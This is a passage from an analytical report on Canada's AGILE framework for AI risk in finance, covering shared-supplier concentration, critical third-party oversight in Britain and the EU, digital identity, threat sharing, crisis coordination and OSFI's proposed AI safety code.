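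General financial literacy is a weaker guide. In a July 2026 report on an American survey, Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues found that people with higher financial literacy could name more types of fraud. The FINRA Foundation, which worked on the survey, reported that people who mentioned threat-based fraud were less likely to have lost money to a scam. Those who mentioned impostors were more likely to have been targeted, perhaps because they learned about such fraud from the attempt. The survey can't establish that knowledge prevented any losses.

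Education may also be least helpful to the people who need it most. OSFI and its partners worry most about vulnerable groups with little knowledge of AI, but in the experiment by Burke and colleagues, people who were already financially literate gained the most. Six months later, less literate participants who had read the text and received no reminder rated their risk of losing money on the fraudulent offers lower than similar people who had received no lesson did. The video showed no such difference between groups. AGILE relies heavily on plain-language written disclosure, so a bank should test its material on customers with low financial literacy before sending it to everyone.

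## Ecosystem resiliency: shared suppliers, digital identity and crisis response

Ecosystem Resiliency, the last part of AGILE, covers risks that a bank can't manage alone. For example, a bank may have to stop work because a company it has never dealt with has failed, and it can't inspect all of its suppliers' suppliers. It also can't give its customers a national digital identity or decide which agency takes charge in a crisis. OSFI and its partners therefore direct most of the actions in this part at the industry as a whole and at government, although they place several measures concerning suppliers under Guardrails.

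### How one failure reaches three banks

Suppose banks A and B buy fraud-screening software from a vendor called Maple, and bank C buys a competing product from Birch. Both products use the same language model, which its developer runs on one company's cloud.

At 9 a.m. a fault shuts down part of the cloud. The model stops responding, so neither vendor's software can score payments. Banks A and B hold every large payment for manual review, and the queues grow faster than staff can clear them. Bank C chose Birch partly because its competitors used Maple, but it has the same problem. Bank A's contingency plan is to switch to Birch, which is also down. By noon, customers of a fourth bank that uses no AI are waiting for money from the other three.

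Because both products run on the same cloud, the backup is much less useful than it looks. Suppose each product is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If cloud outages account for 0.2 of those 0.5 percentage points, both will be down together for more than 17 hours a year.

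Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a handful of vendors operate at the frontier of AI and expects most financial institutions to end up running the same few models. In October 2025, however, the FSB found that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use for critical functions, so an AI outage at that time would probably have disrupted drafting and searching more than payments.

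OSFI and its partners expect open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies, to add suppliers. Brownell (2026) reported in *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors* that Ottawa was still delaying its open banking framework in November 2026.

### CrowdStrike and the 18-day model ban

The final report's main example of a supplier failure is CrowdStrike, a US company that sent out a faulty update to its security software in July 2024. The update crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. OSFI and its partners cite an estimated loss of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. Because the estimate covers only large US companies, it gives little idea of what a similar outage would cost Canadian finance.

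The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one supplier can stop many firms at once. It was not an AI failure, so it does not show that AI makes such outages more likely. An AI failure could also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that still runs after a bad update might give wrong fraud scores for days.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users on 12 June. It restored Fable 5 on 30 June, but restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the US government had approved (The Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry.

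Few banks could have depended on the models, which were only days old. But a Canadian bank that had moved its fraud screening to Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for 18 days without any technical fault. OSFI and its partners had warned in March that suppliers abroad expose institutions to "foreign legal regimes and geopolitical risks".

### What one bank can do about its suppliers

In Guideline B-10, OSFI already expects institutions to manage risks from their suppliers, including concentration risk. AGILE's Guardrails measures mostly apply the same ideas to AI.

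Due diligence means checking a supplier before signing a contract and again later. OSFI and its co-hosts reported that 56% of participants at the May 2025 security workshop named vetting suppliers among their top three internal hurdles. Bank A would ask Maple which model and cloud it uses, how it tests updates and how soon it reports a failure. If Maple then changes its model developer in March and bank A reviews suppliers every January, the bank could have outdated information for ten months, unless its contract requires Maple to report the change.

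Bank A could map its chain and see that it depends on the developer and the cloud, but it would not learn that bank C depends on them too. A supervisor could find these shared dependencies by combining the banks' maps. Participants at the financial stability workshop suggested that supervisors use AI to follow dependencies and incidents in real time, and the final report includes a similar action for the public sector under Innovation. OSFI's map would omit most credit unions. It would need strong protection, because an attacker could use it to find the supplier whose failure would stop the most banks.

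OSFI and its partners recommend concentration limits, which cap how much a bank depends on one supplier, but they suggest no percentage. Suppose a bank lets no supplier support more than half of its ten critical AI services. If it buys five from Maple and five from Birch, and both use the same developer and cloud, it meets the limit but all ten services still depend on that developer and cloud. To prevent this, the bank would have to apply the limit at every level of the supply chain. Even then, three banks could each run half their services on one cloud, and all three would lose those services at once if it failed.

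Exit and substitution plans set out how a bank would leave a supplier or replace it. The right plan depends on how long the disruption lasts.

| Disruption | Likely length | What would keep bank A's fraud screening working |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | Hours | Simple rules on the bank's own computers, with manual review |
| Government ban on a model | Weeks | A different model that the bank has already tested |
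| Supplier's bankruptcy | Permanent | A full move to another supplier, including the bank's data |

If a bank starts testing a second model only on the day it loses its first, approving the replacement under guideline E-23 could take more than 18 days. Thousands of other firms might also have switched to the same model that day and used up its capacity. OSFI and its partners recommend resilience tests that assume "correlated disruption across multiple providers". This is probably the most useful of the supplier measures, because such a test would reveal that bank A's backup shares a cloud with the product it replaces.

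### Why banks can't simply demand more or spread their business

In the final report, OSFI and its partners say that even Canada's largest institutions may have limited influence over contracts, transparency and how quickly a provider fixes a problem. Suppose a bank pays $50 million a year to a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion. Because the bank provides only 0.05% of that revenue and would need two years to move its systems elsewhere, the company can refuse an unusual contract term without much fear of losing the customer. A credit union will usually have to accept the standard terms, but it remains accountable for what the supplier does, as does the bank.

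A regulator could try to reduce dependence on shared suppliers by requiring institutions to use several AI providers. OSFI and its co-hosts wrote after the October 2025 workshop that this would not be simple, because there are few suppliers and it is hard to leave one. Participants generally agreed that the market and each firm's strategy should determine the choice of supplier. The institutions among them had a financial interest in this view, because they would have had to pay for the additional suppliers.

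But there are strong practical objections to requiring two models for every task. A small bank would have to test, secure and monitor both. It might have to use a weaker supplier to meet the rule, and the security workshop had warned that smaller AI providers may lack the controls to withstand a failure. Two models on the same cloud would still fail together if that cloud went down. Even on separate clouds, two models might make related errors, as Ross and colleagues found.

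### From legislation to certification

At the October workshop, OSFI and its co-hosts asked which action would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. Participants could choose two.

| Option | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Legislation on AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| Enhanced disclosure requirements | 33% |
| Shifting AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
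| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

About 50 people answered, and legislation led certification by only about four people, though some may have chosen both. A major outage of Amazon's cloud nine days earlier could also have affected the result. Still, many respondents worked for regulated firms, which don't often ask for new financial legislation.

Participants also urged the hosts to explore extending Canadian regulation to critical suppliers. They recommended Britain's regime for critical third parties as one model. The hosts raised the possibility of designating some AI infrastructure as "systemically important". The earlier security workshop had suggested exploring more regulatory oversight of key AI suppliers.

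In the final report, OSFI and its partners still warn that many critical providers operate outside financial regulation. Their four recommendations on suppliers, under a heading that includes the word "oversight", are to raise contract standards, set uniform disclosure requirements, require suppliers to reveal their own dependencies, and develop certification and shared inventories of approved providers. None calls for legislation or gives a regulator power over a supplier, and the British regime does not appear. A regulator could in principle set the "requirements", but in introducing these actions, OSFI and its partners give the task of creating common standards to "financial sector participants".

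OSFI and its partners don't explain the change. Regulators may have been reluctant to recommend a law that the government would have to propose, especially since the Department of Finance was a sponsor. A smaller change also reduced the regulators' role. The security workshop had suggested an inventory of certified suppliers that industry and regulators would approve together, but the final report does not mention who would approve it.

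Certification could save a lot of duplicated work. If 50 institutions each spend $80,000 a year checking Maple, together they spend $4 million. One thorough audit might cost $400,000, and small institutions would get a better review than they could afford alone. Standard contract language, another idea from the security workshop, would help them similarly.

Large providers could still refuse to take part, though they would find it harder to refuse 50 customers than one. An approved list could also make concentration worse if every bank chose from the same five suppliers and new ones couldn't afford the audit. All 50 institutions would also miss any flaw that the auditor missed.

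The final report recommends that critical suppliers meet benchmarks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but it doesn't name a particular standard. Many ISO certificates cover a company's procedures. A supplier with sound procedures for testing updates could still release a bad update, so a bank would need a fallback even if its supplier were certified.

### How Britain and the European Union oversee suppliers

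In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, generally on the advice of the financial regulators. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no supplier had been designated as the first anniversary approached. The workshop participants therefore recommended the regime in October 2025 before it had been applied to any supplier.

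The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA oversees the four companies jointly with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

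The regulators can demand information from a designated company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the main duties that regulators can impose on a company: testing how it would cope with severe scenarios, assessing itself against the rules, undergoing reviews by independent experts, and reporting incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms.

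If the cloud company in the example were designated, it would have to tell the three banks directly about the fault. Without that duty, the banks might learn of it from Maple and Birch. Regulators could also have examined the company's testing beforehand. But they oversee only the services a designated company provides to the financial sector, and financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

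The model developer in the example would not be subject to this oversight unless the Treasury designated it too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the first four companies designated. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through their clouds, so the regulators may already be able to examine some AI services. The law does not limit how many companies the Treasury can designate.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, have designated 19 technology companies as critical. The list includes IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. One authority leads the oversight of each company and can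 request documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a company ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. They would probably hesitate, because cutting banks off from their cloud would cause the kind of disruption the law is supposed to prevent.

Neither the British nor the EU regime has operated long enough to show whether it prevents outages. Canadian banks may benefit a little if a global cloud company improves its procedures everywhere to satisfy British and EU regulators. But OSFI has no right to the information the company gives British regulators about its services there. A Canadian law could require designated suppliers to give OSFI the same documents, which would cost them less than complying with a completely different set of rules.

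### Canada's new cyber law

The closest Canadian legislation is Bill C-8, which received royal assent in June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) said the bill would strengthen cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and other sectors. The bill created the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, which will require operators of vital services and systems to run cybersecurity programmes.

These duties are not yet in force. Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* explains that most will start on dates set by cabinet order and that regulations will supply many practical details. BLG's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025) calls the obligations "stringent and broad", but they apply to designated operators. A bank could therefore face stricter duties to manage its suppliers without gaining more influence over them. The act is closer to a legally binding version of parts of B-10 and B-13 than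 to Britain's oversight of cloud companies.

### Secure digital identity

Criminals can use AI to produce a convincing face, voice or document for a synthetic identity, so a bank needs proof that doesn't depend on appearance. A secure digital identity can use cryptography to provide that proof. For example, a province checks a resident's documents in person and puts a signed digital credential on her phone. When she opens an account, the bank sends the phone a random number. The phone signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the device, so a criminal with even a perfect deepfake of her face would lack the key. The bank then uses public keys to check her signature and the province's.

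This would not stop a criminal who got the credential by deceiving the province, or a fraudster who persuades a real customer to send money. The signature algorithm would also need to be replaceable, like the rest of a bank's cryptography.

Canada, like most countries, has no universally adopted digital identity system, as OSFI and its partners acknowledge. The federal government issues passports, while the provinces issue driver's licences and birth certificates. A national system would need both levels of government to cooperate, or at least credentials that every bank could read. It would also need to limit what the issuer learns, since a government that received a message at each login could track where people bank. People without smartphones would need another method that was just as secure, because criminals would otherwise claim not to have a phone to avoid the stricter check.

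The final report's recommendation is only to "evaluate the establishment of a national strategy", well short of issuing credentials. Its more immediate proposal is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code or a physical key. OSFI and its partners call this "low-cost, high-impact", and banks can introduce it without waiting for government. A physical key that works only on the bank's real website protects better against phone scams than a code, which a criminal can talk a customer into reading out.

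### Sharing information about threats

Suppose a criminal group uses the same new attack on a different bank each day from Monday to Friday. The first bank recognises the attack by the end of Monday. If it takes three days to remove personal information and circulate a warning, the warning will arrive on Thursday evening and help only the fifth bank, whereas one sent on Monday evening would help all four remaining banks.

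OSFI and its partners name anonymisation as one cause of delays in sharing warnings, along with privacy rules and competition between firms. A bank that warns its competitors reveals its own weakness, and if the warning leaks, customers may leave. The bank also does the work of preparing the warning while others get most of the benefit, so it would prefer to receive warnings without sending them.

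How much of an obstacle privacy is depends on what banks share. Malicious code or the address of a fake website usually doesn't identify a customer, so banks can circulate it quickly. Details of an account that received stolen money can identify its owner, who may be a criminal or another victim. PIPEDA lets companies share personal information without consent in some cases to detect or prevent fraud. Canada's money laundering law also lets banks exchange information voluntarily under a code of practice that the Privacy Commissioner has approved. Part of the problem is therefore that banks are unsure what they may share, and clearer guidance could reduce that uncertainty without a new law.

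Existing channels, such as suspicious transaction reports, mostly carry information between firms and government. FINTRAC also shares information with OSFI about banks' compliance because, as OSFI explains, a compliance failure "could indicate weakness" in a bank's other controls. These channels don't necessarily warn the next bank that criminals target. Each bank sees only its own part of a criminal network that may also include casinos, payment companies and accounts abroad.

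AGILE recommends sharing anonymised threat indicators, incidents and near misses, and removing barriers to voluntary exchange. For the longer term, it recommends a legal and privacy framework and standard formats. With a standard format, a bank's software can read a warning about a fake website and block the site within seconds, without waiting for an employee to read a PDF. Faster sharing would also spread mistakes faster. If one bank wrongly linked a customer's account to fraud and ten others acted on it, she could lose access to banking altogether. The final report proposes no way for her to correct the shared record.

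### Who takes charge in a crisis

In the example, nobody knows for the first hour after the cloud fails whether the cause is an accident or an attack. OSFI supervises the three banks, the Bank of Canada oversees the main payment systems, and provincial regulators supervise most of the affected credit unions. If the cause were an attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would help with the response and police would investigate. All of these bodies need information from the cloud company, which no Canadian financial regulator supervises.

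Firms would also report to different agencies. OSFI expects banks to report serious technology incidents within 24 hours. Payment service providers, such as digital wallet companies, must report incidents to the Bank of Canada, which reminded them of this duty in June 2026, according to BLG (2026). If each agency waited for its own reports, the agencies could take hours to see that banks and payment companies had the same problem.

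The Bank of Canada leads the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which brings together large banks, payment systems and federal authorities to coordinate their response to major operational failures. OSFI and its partners call the existing arrangements "a solid foundation" but warn of blind spots, including information and systems split among agencies. They recommend clearer roles, better plans for failures at critical suppliers, and AI tools that let supervisors track outages in real time. The October workshop had also suggested a national AI coordination group as one option, but the final report omits it.

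Clearly defined roles may fail in a real outage, so the agencies would need to practise them. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) recommends system-wide exercises with AI-enabled scenarios. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that FSB chair Andrew Bailey told firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

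A good exercise would remove something the participants take for granted. For example, the organisers could announce that the agencies' video calls run on the failed cloud, then release a fake video of a bank's chief executive saying the bank is insolvent. The regulators would have to find another way to talk and agree on who denies the rumour. Danielsson argues that a shock manageable on a calm day can become systemic during a liquidity crisis, so the exercise should sometimes be set in a week when markets are already falling.

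### GRI's seven proposals

The Global Risk Institute's own follow-up to the joint report, *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience*, goes further, with seven proposals based on practice in other countries.

| GRI's proposal | Models | Nearest action in AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Designate critical AI providers as essential financial infrastructure | EU, UK | Contract standards and certification |
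| Digital identity with cryptographic verification | Estonia, EU | Evaluate a national strategy |
| AI literacy for everyone | Singapore, Hong Kong | Training for staff and education for consumers |
| A national AI innovation and defence programme with shared capabilities | Australia, Japan, UK, Singapore | AI defences at each firm |
| Regulatory innovation zones with faster approvals | UK, Hong Kong | Sandboxes |
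| Real-time coordination of financial crime intelligence | UK, Singapore | Voluntary sharing of threat information |
| Separate oversight for agentic AI | Singapore, UK, China, US | Firms' own rules on human approval |

The designation proposal revives an idea that most participants supported in October 2025. GRI may have found this easier to recommend because it is not a government body. The proposed shared defence programme would help small institutions that can't afford their own security teams. But if every bank relied on the same defensive software, one bad update could stop them all, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. The programme would need to release updates to a few institutions at a time and make sure each could keep working without the software.

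GRI suggests that carrying out even some of the proposals within three to five years would put Canada among the world's leaders in governing AI in finance. This gives the proposals a rough timetable, which AGILE lacks, but five years is long compared with the 18 days in which a model became unavailable and then returned.

The federal government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, with about $2.3 billion in funding. Global Risk Institute's *Advancing AI for All* (2026) compares the strategy with the seven proposals and rates AI literacy as "fully addressed" and the other six as "partially addressed". These ratings are generous. For critical providers, GRI credits the strategy's investment in Canadian computing, which could reduce dependence on foreign companies, but the strategy does not designate any critical providers or name financial services as a priority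 sector. A Canadian cloud would also need oversight if most banks moved to it, because a domestic supplier can fail as suddenly as a foreign one.

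## From voluntary advice to possible minimum standards

GRI's proposals, like most of AGILE, will have no effect unless firms or governments act on them. OSFI can't penalise a bank for ignoring a forum report, but the bank may follow the advice anyway because its supervisor asks about the same subject, its lawyers recommend it, or it wants a good reputation. In October 2026 Routledge suggested that voluntary adoption might not be enough, and that OSFI might set minimum standards for AI.

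### How advice takes hold without a rule

Supervisors' questions probably matter most. Suppose a bank has no plan for replacing the supplier of its AI fraud screening. AGILE recommends such a plan, and B-10 already expects institutions to prepare for losing an important supplier. A supervisor reviewing the bank's third-party risk can therefore ask for the plan without mentioning AGILE, and the bank can't refuse on the grounds that AGILE is voluntary.

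In its Annual Risk Outlook, OSFI planned several reviews in which such questions could come up. These were targeted work on third-party risk, a fourth round of data collection about suppliers, and checks on whether institutions were ready for the operational resilience expectations that took effect on 1 September 2026. OSFI may act on unsatisfactory answers, as it does in mortgage lending. When lenders fall short of the guideline on mortgage underwriting, it writes, "we implement supervisory consequences".

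Many of AGILE's actions have no such backing.

| AGILE action | Who is likely to ask about it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exit plans for AI suppliers | OSFI | B-10 covers suppliers |
| Tests that assume several suppliers fail together | OSFI | E-21 covers operational resilience |
| Telling customers when they are dealing with AI | Perhaps FCAC | It supervises consumer protection, but no federal law requires this notice |
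| Letting customers opt out of AI | Probably nobody | Customers have no general right to opt out |
| An industry consortium for training | Probably nobody | No single firm is responsible for it |

AGILE will therefore probably have the most effect where OSFI already had a guideline, and the least where its proposals are new.

Reputation may fill part of the gap. A bank that appears in Evident's ranking has a reason to publish an AI policy that resembles AGILE, but a small lender has less reason because its customers rarely compare AI policies. Reputation also gives banks little reason to maintain controls that outsiders can't see, such as regular tests of a kill switch. A customer who sued a bank might cite AGILE as evidence of what a careful bank would have done, though the report's disclaimer would weaken the argument.

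### How law firms read the report

Within weeks of the report's release, law firms were describing it to their clients in different ways. McMillan's *OSFI Pivots To “AGILE” Framework For Effective Management Of AI Risks* (2026) gave the strongest reading, telling institutions that the framework "signals an expectation" that they will integrate AI strategy across governance, risk management and business functions. It advised them to "take proactive steps to operationalize" AGILE and to expect regulators to clarify how existing rules apply.

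Fasken was more cautious and repeated the warning not to interpret the report as regulatory guidance. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall (DWW) described AGILE's contents as "suggested implementation priorities". In the trade press, Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks* contrasted the projected $298 billion GDP gain with the risks to wealth managers.

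Fasken and DWW described the report's formal status more accurately than McMillan did, but McMillan may have given the better forecast, since Routledge said six months later that new standards would probably build on the forum's work. McMillan had made a similar forecast before, calling the first forum's report "a prelude to enhanced OSFI guidance" in the title of its *AI in Financial Services*. OSFI later extended E-23 to cover AI, although it might have done so without the forum.

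Law firms also earn fees when clients decide they have work to do, and a lawyer risks little by recommending more preparation than a supervisor will demand. The three firms mostly summarised the report, and none examined whether its recommendations would work, so their attention to AGILE is not evidence of its quality.

### What a supervisor could not check

A supervisor would have trouble checking whether a bank follows AGILE. For example, firms are supposed to "define, test, and enforce" kill switches, but a bank could switch off one model in a test environment, write a memo about it, and say it had followed the advice.

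A supervisor could check a version such as this: "Twice a year, the head of trading technology switches off each live trading model during market hours. Trading stops within 10 seconds, and staff take control of the open positions within five minutes." The numbers are invented, but this version includes an owner, a frequency and two thresholds, all of which AGILE's version lacks.

OSFI has written measurable limits for other risks. In 2025 it capped the share of each lender's new uninsured mortgages that exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. If a lender had a cap of 15% and issued $2 billion of uninsured mortgages, an examiner would only have to check that no more than $300 million of them exceeded that multiple. No single measure of AI risk is this simple, and a poorly chosen one could reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, a bank could train more employees without making any of them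 harder to deceive. But OSFI could measure how long a bank takes to shut down an AI agent or restore a service.

Some of AGILE's actions also have no deadline and are not assigned to anyone. For example, OSFI and its partners recommend clearer roles "across agencies" in a crisis but do not say which agency should clarify them. They also tell firms to set "clear success outcomes and metrics" for new AI projects but set none for AGILE.

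The AGILE framework's actions do not vary with the size of the firm. OSFI and its partners acknowledge that smaller firms may have little or no AI expertise and often depend more heavily on suppliers. Yet the only mention of size in the framework is a hope that institutions "of all sizes" will share information about threats. Suppose 60 of the roughly 90 actions apply to an individual firm, and each takes one employee three weeks a year. That adds up to 180 weeks, or about four full-time jobs. A large bank would hardly notice the extra work, but a credit union with 100 employees would have to commit 4% of its staff. The credit union would benefit from a list of the ten actions to do first.

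AGILE's vagueness has an advantage, because general advice stays correct for longer. OSFI and its partners describe the framework as "built to evolve" with AI, but they do not say who will revise it or when, so it could become outdated without anyone noticing.

OSFI could find out with little effort whether firms are using the framework. It already has answers from the questionnaire that it and FCAC sent to institutions in 2023. In a new round, it could ask about a dozen specific practices, such as whether each AI agent has its own identity and when the firm last tested a replacement for its main AI supplier. It could then check the answers by inspecting a sample of firms.

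### Fourteen jurisdictions and few AI rules

Firms also complain about vagueness. OSFI and its partners warn that financial regulation in 14 jurisdictions creates "a matrix of guidelines, rules, and legislation", and many Canadian institutions also have to follow foreign rules. Yet Canadian financial regulators have issued little guidance specific to AI. Institutions may hesitate to invest if they don't know what compliance requires now or what regulators might restrict later.

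For example, a bank might offer an AI assistant that recommends mutual funds. OSFI would be concerned with the risk to the bank, and FCAC with the bank's obligations to consumers. Provincial securities regulators would ask whether the funds suit the customer, and privacy authorities would ask how the assistant uses her data. Each might want a different explanation of the same recommendation.

This complaint combines two problems. Having many regulators is a reason to coordinate them, and having few AI rules could be a reason to write more. Firms that ask for certainty usually want coordination and may resist new rules. The figure of 14 also overstates the burden somewhat, because provincial and territorial securities regulators coordinate many of their rules.

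OSFI and its partners refer to "perceived" uncertainty and "perceived fragmentation", which suggests that they were not convinced the problem was as large as firms claimed. They don't estimate how much investment this uncertainty has prevented. They mainly recommend that regulators begin clarifying how existing rules apply to AI and align their messages "where possible". They also recommend harmonised guidance and sandboxes.

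Clarifying how existing rules apply to AI is a sensible start. In their 2024 risk report, OSFI and FCAC pointed out that their existing rules covered many of the concerns about AI, including model risk, suppliers and cybersecurity. The July bulletin followed this approach, and McCarthy Tétrault said that OSFI "usefully maps" its advice on AI agents to guidelines that institutions already follow. A compliance team can add that advice to its existing checks on technology and suppliers.

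But OSFI can clarify only its own guidelines. To help the bank with the mutual fund assistant, several agencies would have to answer practical questions together, such as what the bank has to record about each recommendation and whether one explanation can satisfy all the agencies. Clarification also can't add a threshold that the original rule lacks. If B-13 sets no maximum time for shutting down an AI agent, a bulletin explaining B-13 can't set one.

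### AI in OSFI's 2026 risk outlooks

Over the course of 2026, OSFI gave AI more prominence and began to talk about stricter standards.

| Date in 2026 | What OSFI did |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Published AGILE with GRI |
| 14 April | Placed AI among "other risks" in its Annual Risk Outlook |
| 29 April | Warned institutions about frontier AI |
| July | Suggested controls for generative and agentic AI |
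| 7 October | Said it was considering a "safety code" |
| 8 October | Focused its fall risk update on frontier AI |

In the April outlook, OSFI named three top risks: mortgages and other loans secured by real estate, dealings with lightly regulated firms such as hedge funds, and funding and liquidity. AI ranked below them, in a group that also included cyberattacks and third parties. Despite the lower rank, OSFI wrote that AI "amplifies existing risks at institutions". A cyberattack that uses AI could cause the kind of deposit run that OSFI ranked among its top concerns.

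OSFI's plans for supervising insurers included monitoring how they build AI into their core operations. Its plan for banks covered cloud services, suppliers and cyber risk but did not mention AI.

OSFI also wrote in April that the main risks to institutions "do not change dramatically year to year". Six months later, it devoted its Semi-Annual Risk Outlook to how frontier AI can make several of them worse. This focus suggests that OSFI thought its spring assessment of AI needed the most revision, but it doesn't necessarily mean that OSFI now considers AI more dangerous than mortgages.

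Routledge still wanted firms to adopt AI, but he too now put more weight on managing its risks. In October 2025 he had asked institutions whether they were bold enough. Now, according to The Canadian Press, he called resilience "a competitive advantage" and said that institutions which use AI responsibly while managing its risks would be in a position to thrive.

### The proposed safety code

Routledge raised the idea of an AI "safety code" at GRI's summit in Toronto on 7 October. Chouiekh reported that OSFI, which had mostly taken a hands-off approach to AI, was considering minimum standards for banks' use of AI. Routledge attributed the change to AI's rapid advance. He pointed to Mythos and other frontier models that criminals could use for cyberattacks, and to agents that operate with minimal human oversight, a prospect he called "frightening".

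He also thought Canadian banks were generally prepared, though some more than others. OSFI wanted a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that weaknesses at one institution would be less likely to spread to the firms it deals with.

The code would go further than OSFI's earlier advice. Routledge said it would probably build on the forum's work and on OSFI's collaboration with the Financial Stability Board, so AGILE could supply some of the content of future standards. OSFI had no draft or approved timeline in October, but Routledge said a consultation could come as early as spring, which would be 2027.

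BLG was already describing the updated E-23 in November 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. Even if OSFI consulted on the code in spring 2027 and finished it by the end of that year, giving institutions the same 18 months would mean the code applied only from the middle of 2029. OSFI could move faster by keeping the code short, or use a regulatory notice for the most urgent parts.

Calling something a "safety code" doesn't settle its legal form. If OSFI issued the code as a guideline, its minimum standards would not be law, and their effect would depend on how firmly supervisors insisted on them. A precise guideline could still change what banks do more than a vague law would. For example, if it required a bank to be able to stop any payment agent within one minute, a supervisor could pick an agent during a visit and time the shutdown.

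Routledge has since spoken more about loosening rules than adding them. On 2 November he said OSFI was raising its tolerance for risk to encourage "creative destruction", as McIntyre reported in *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure* (2026). In June OSFI had lowered an extra capital requirement for the largest banks from 3.5% to 3% of their risk-weighted assets. In September Routledge said OSFI would consider lower capital requirements for smaller lenders and fewer barriers to new competitors.

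These plans are compatible with a safety code. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but it doesn't restart a payment system or stop an attacker from moving on to the next bank. OSFI could reasonably accept a higher risk that a single badly run lender fails while demanding more protection against failures that spread. New and smaller lenders are likely to have the least AI expertise, so easier entry would strengthen the case for a minimum standard.

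As of 5 December, OSFI had announced no draft or consultation. On 4 December, OSFI (2026) said that Routledge would speak at the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, on 8 December about OSFI's "evolving approach to risk" and how a stable financial system can support competition and innovation. The announcement did not mention the code.

### Whether OSFI should set minimums

Routledge had earlier argued for waiting. Insurance Business reported that he told a Thomson Reuters conference that if OSFI tried to regulate such a new technology, "we would probably be acting too early" and might do more harm than good. He argued that standing back would let institutions innovate. He said boards and executives had to work out how to use AI, and "we don't want to interfere".

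Detailed rules can become outdated. If a regulator had required banks in 2020 to identify callers by their voices, banks would now be legally bound to rely on a check that cheap cloning tools can defeat. A rule about outcomes, such as requiring banks to restore payments within four hours, would last longer because banks could change their technology whenever they found something better.

Letting firms experiment is also useful, since they often can't discover a tool's weaknesses without using it. A minimum standard could exempt small trials. For example, OSFI might let a bank test a payment agent with few formalities if the agent could move no more than $10,000 in total, and require the bank to meet the full standard before raising the limit.

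Supporters of voluntary principles can also argue that regulators have the tools they need. OSFI's guidelines apply to AI without naming every kind of system. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, made a similar argument about the United States in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. He wrote that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but that examiners could use existing tools to check that AI systems operate safely. This approach works if examiners demand similar evidence from each bank. Without common thresholds, the result depends on which examiner a bank gets and how much that examiner knows about AI.

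Routledge admitted that by standing back, OSFI accepted that AI could lead to "unintended and unwanted risk concentrations". His later argument for a minimum standard is about this kind of shared danger.

Weak firms can put strong ones at risk. Suppose ten banks share a payment network, and a serious breach at any of them would disrupt all ten. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of such a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 5%. If two of the banks neglect their controls and have a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 13%. The other eight can't remove that extra risk by improving their own systems. They could refuse to deal with the two weak banks, but they may not know which banks are weak.

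Competition can also reward firms for launching AI too early. OSFI and its partners acknowledge in the final report that "moving too quickly" without proper risk management can harm operations and consumers. Suppose two banks can each launch an AI agent now or spend six months testing it. If only one launches now, it takes customers worth $30 million in profit from the other. Each early launch also creates expected losses of $20 million for the bank and $25 million for customers and other firms. Each bank is $10 million better off launching early, whatever the other does. But if both launch early, neither gains customers, each loses $20 million, and customers and other firms lose $50 million in total. If both were required to test first, neither would lose customers to the other by waiting.

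Many banks have held back from AI without being required to, partly over security concerns, so the argument about haste is weaker in practice than it looks in the example. The argument about failures spreading between banks is stronger, because a bank that is careful with AI can still be harmed by failures at one that isn't.

Minimum standards also have drawbacks. Large banks can afford compliance staff more easily than new lenders can, so a long code could protect large banks from competition. Some firms might also stop improving once they met the minimum. In November Routledge warned that if regulation focused entirely on stability, "the industry itself will stop innovating". He was talking about banking in general, but the concern applies to AI too.

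These objections support a short code better than they support having no code. OSFI could set minimums for failures that spread quickly, such as an agent that can't be stopped or a critical service with no fallback, and leave budgeting assistants, training and most internal tools to voluntary advice. It could also scale the requirements by how much money an agent controls, so that a small lender with a simple chatbot would have little to do.

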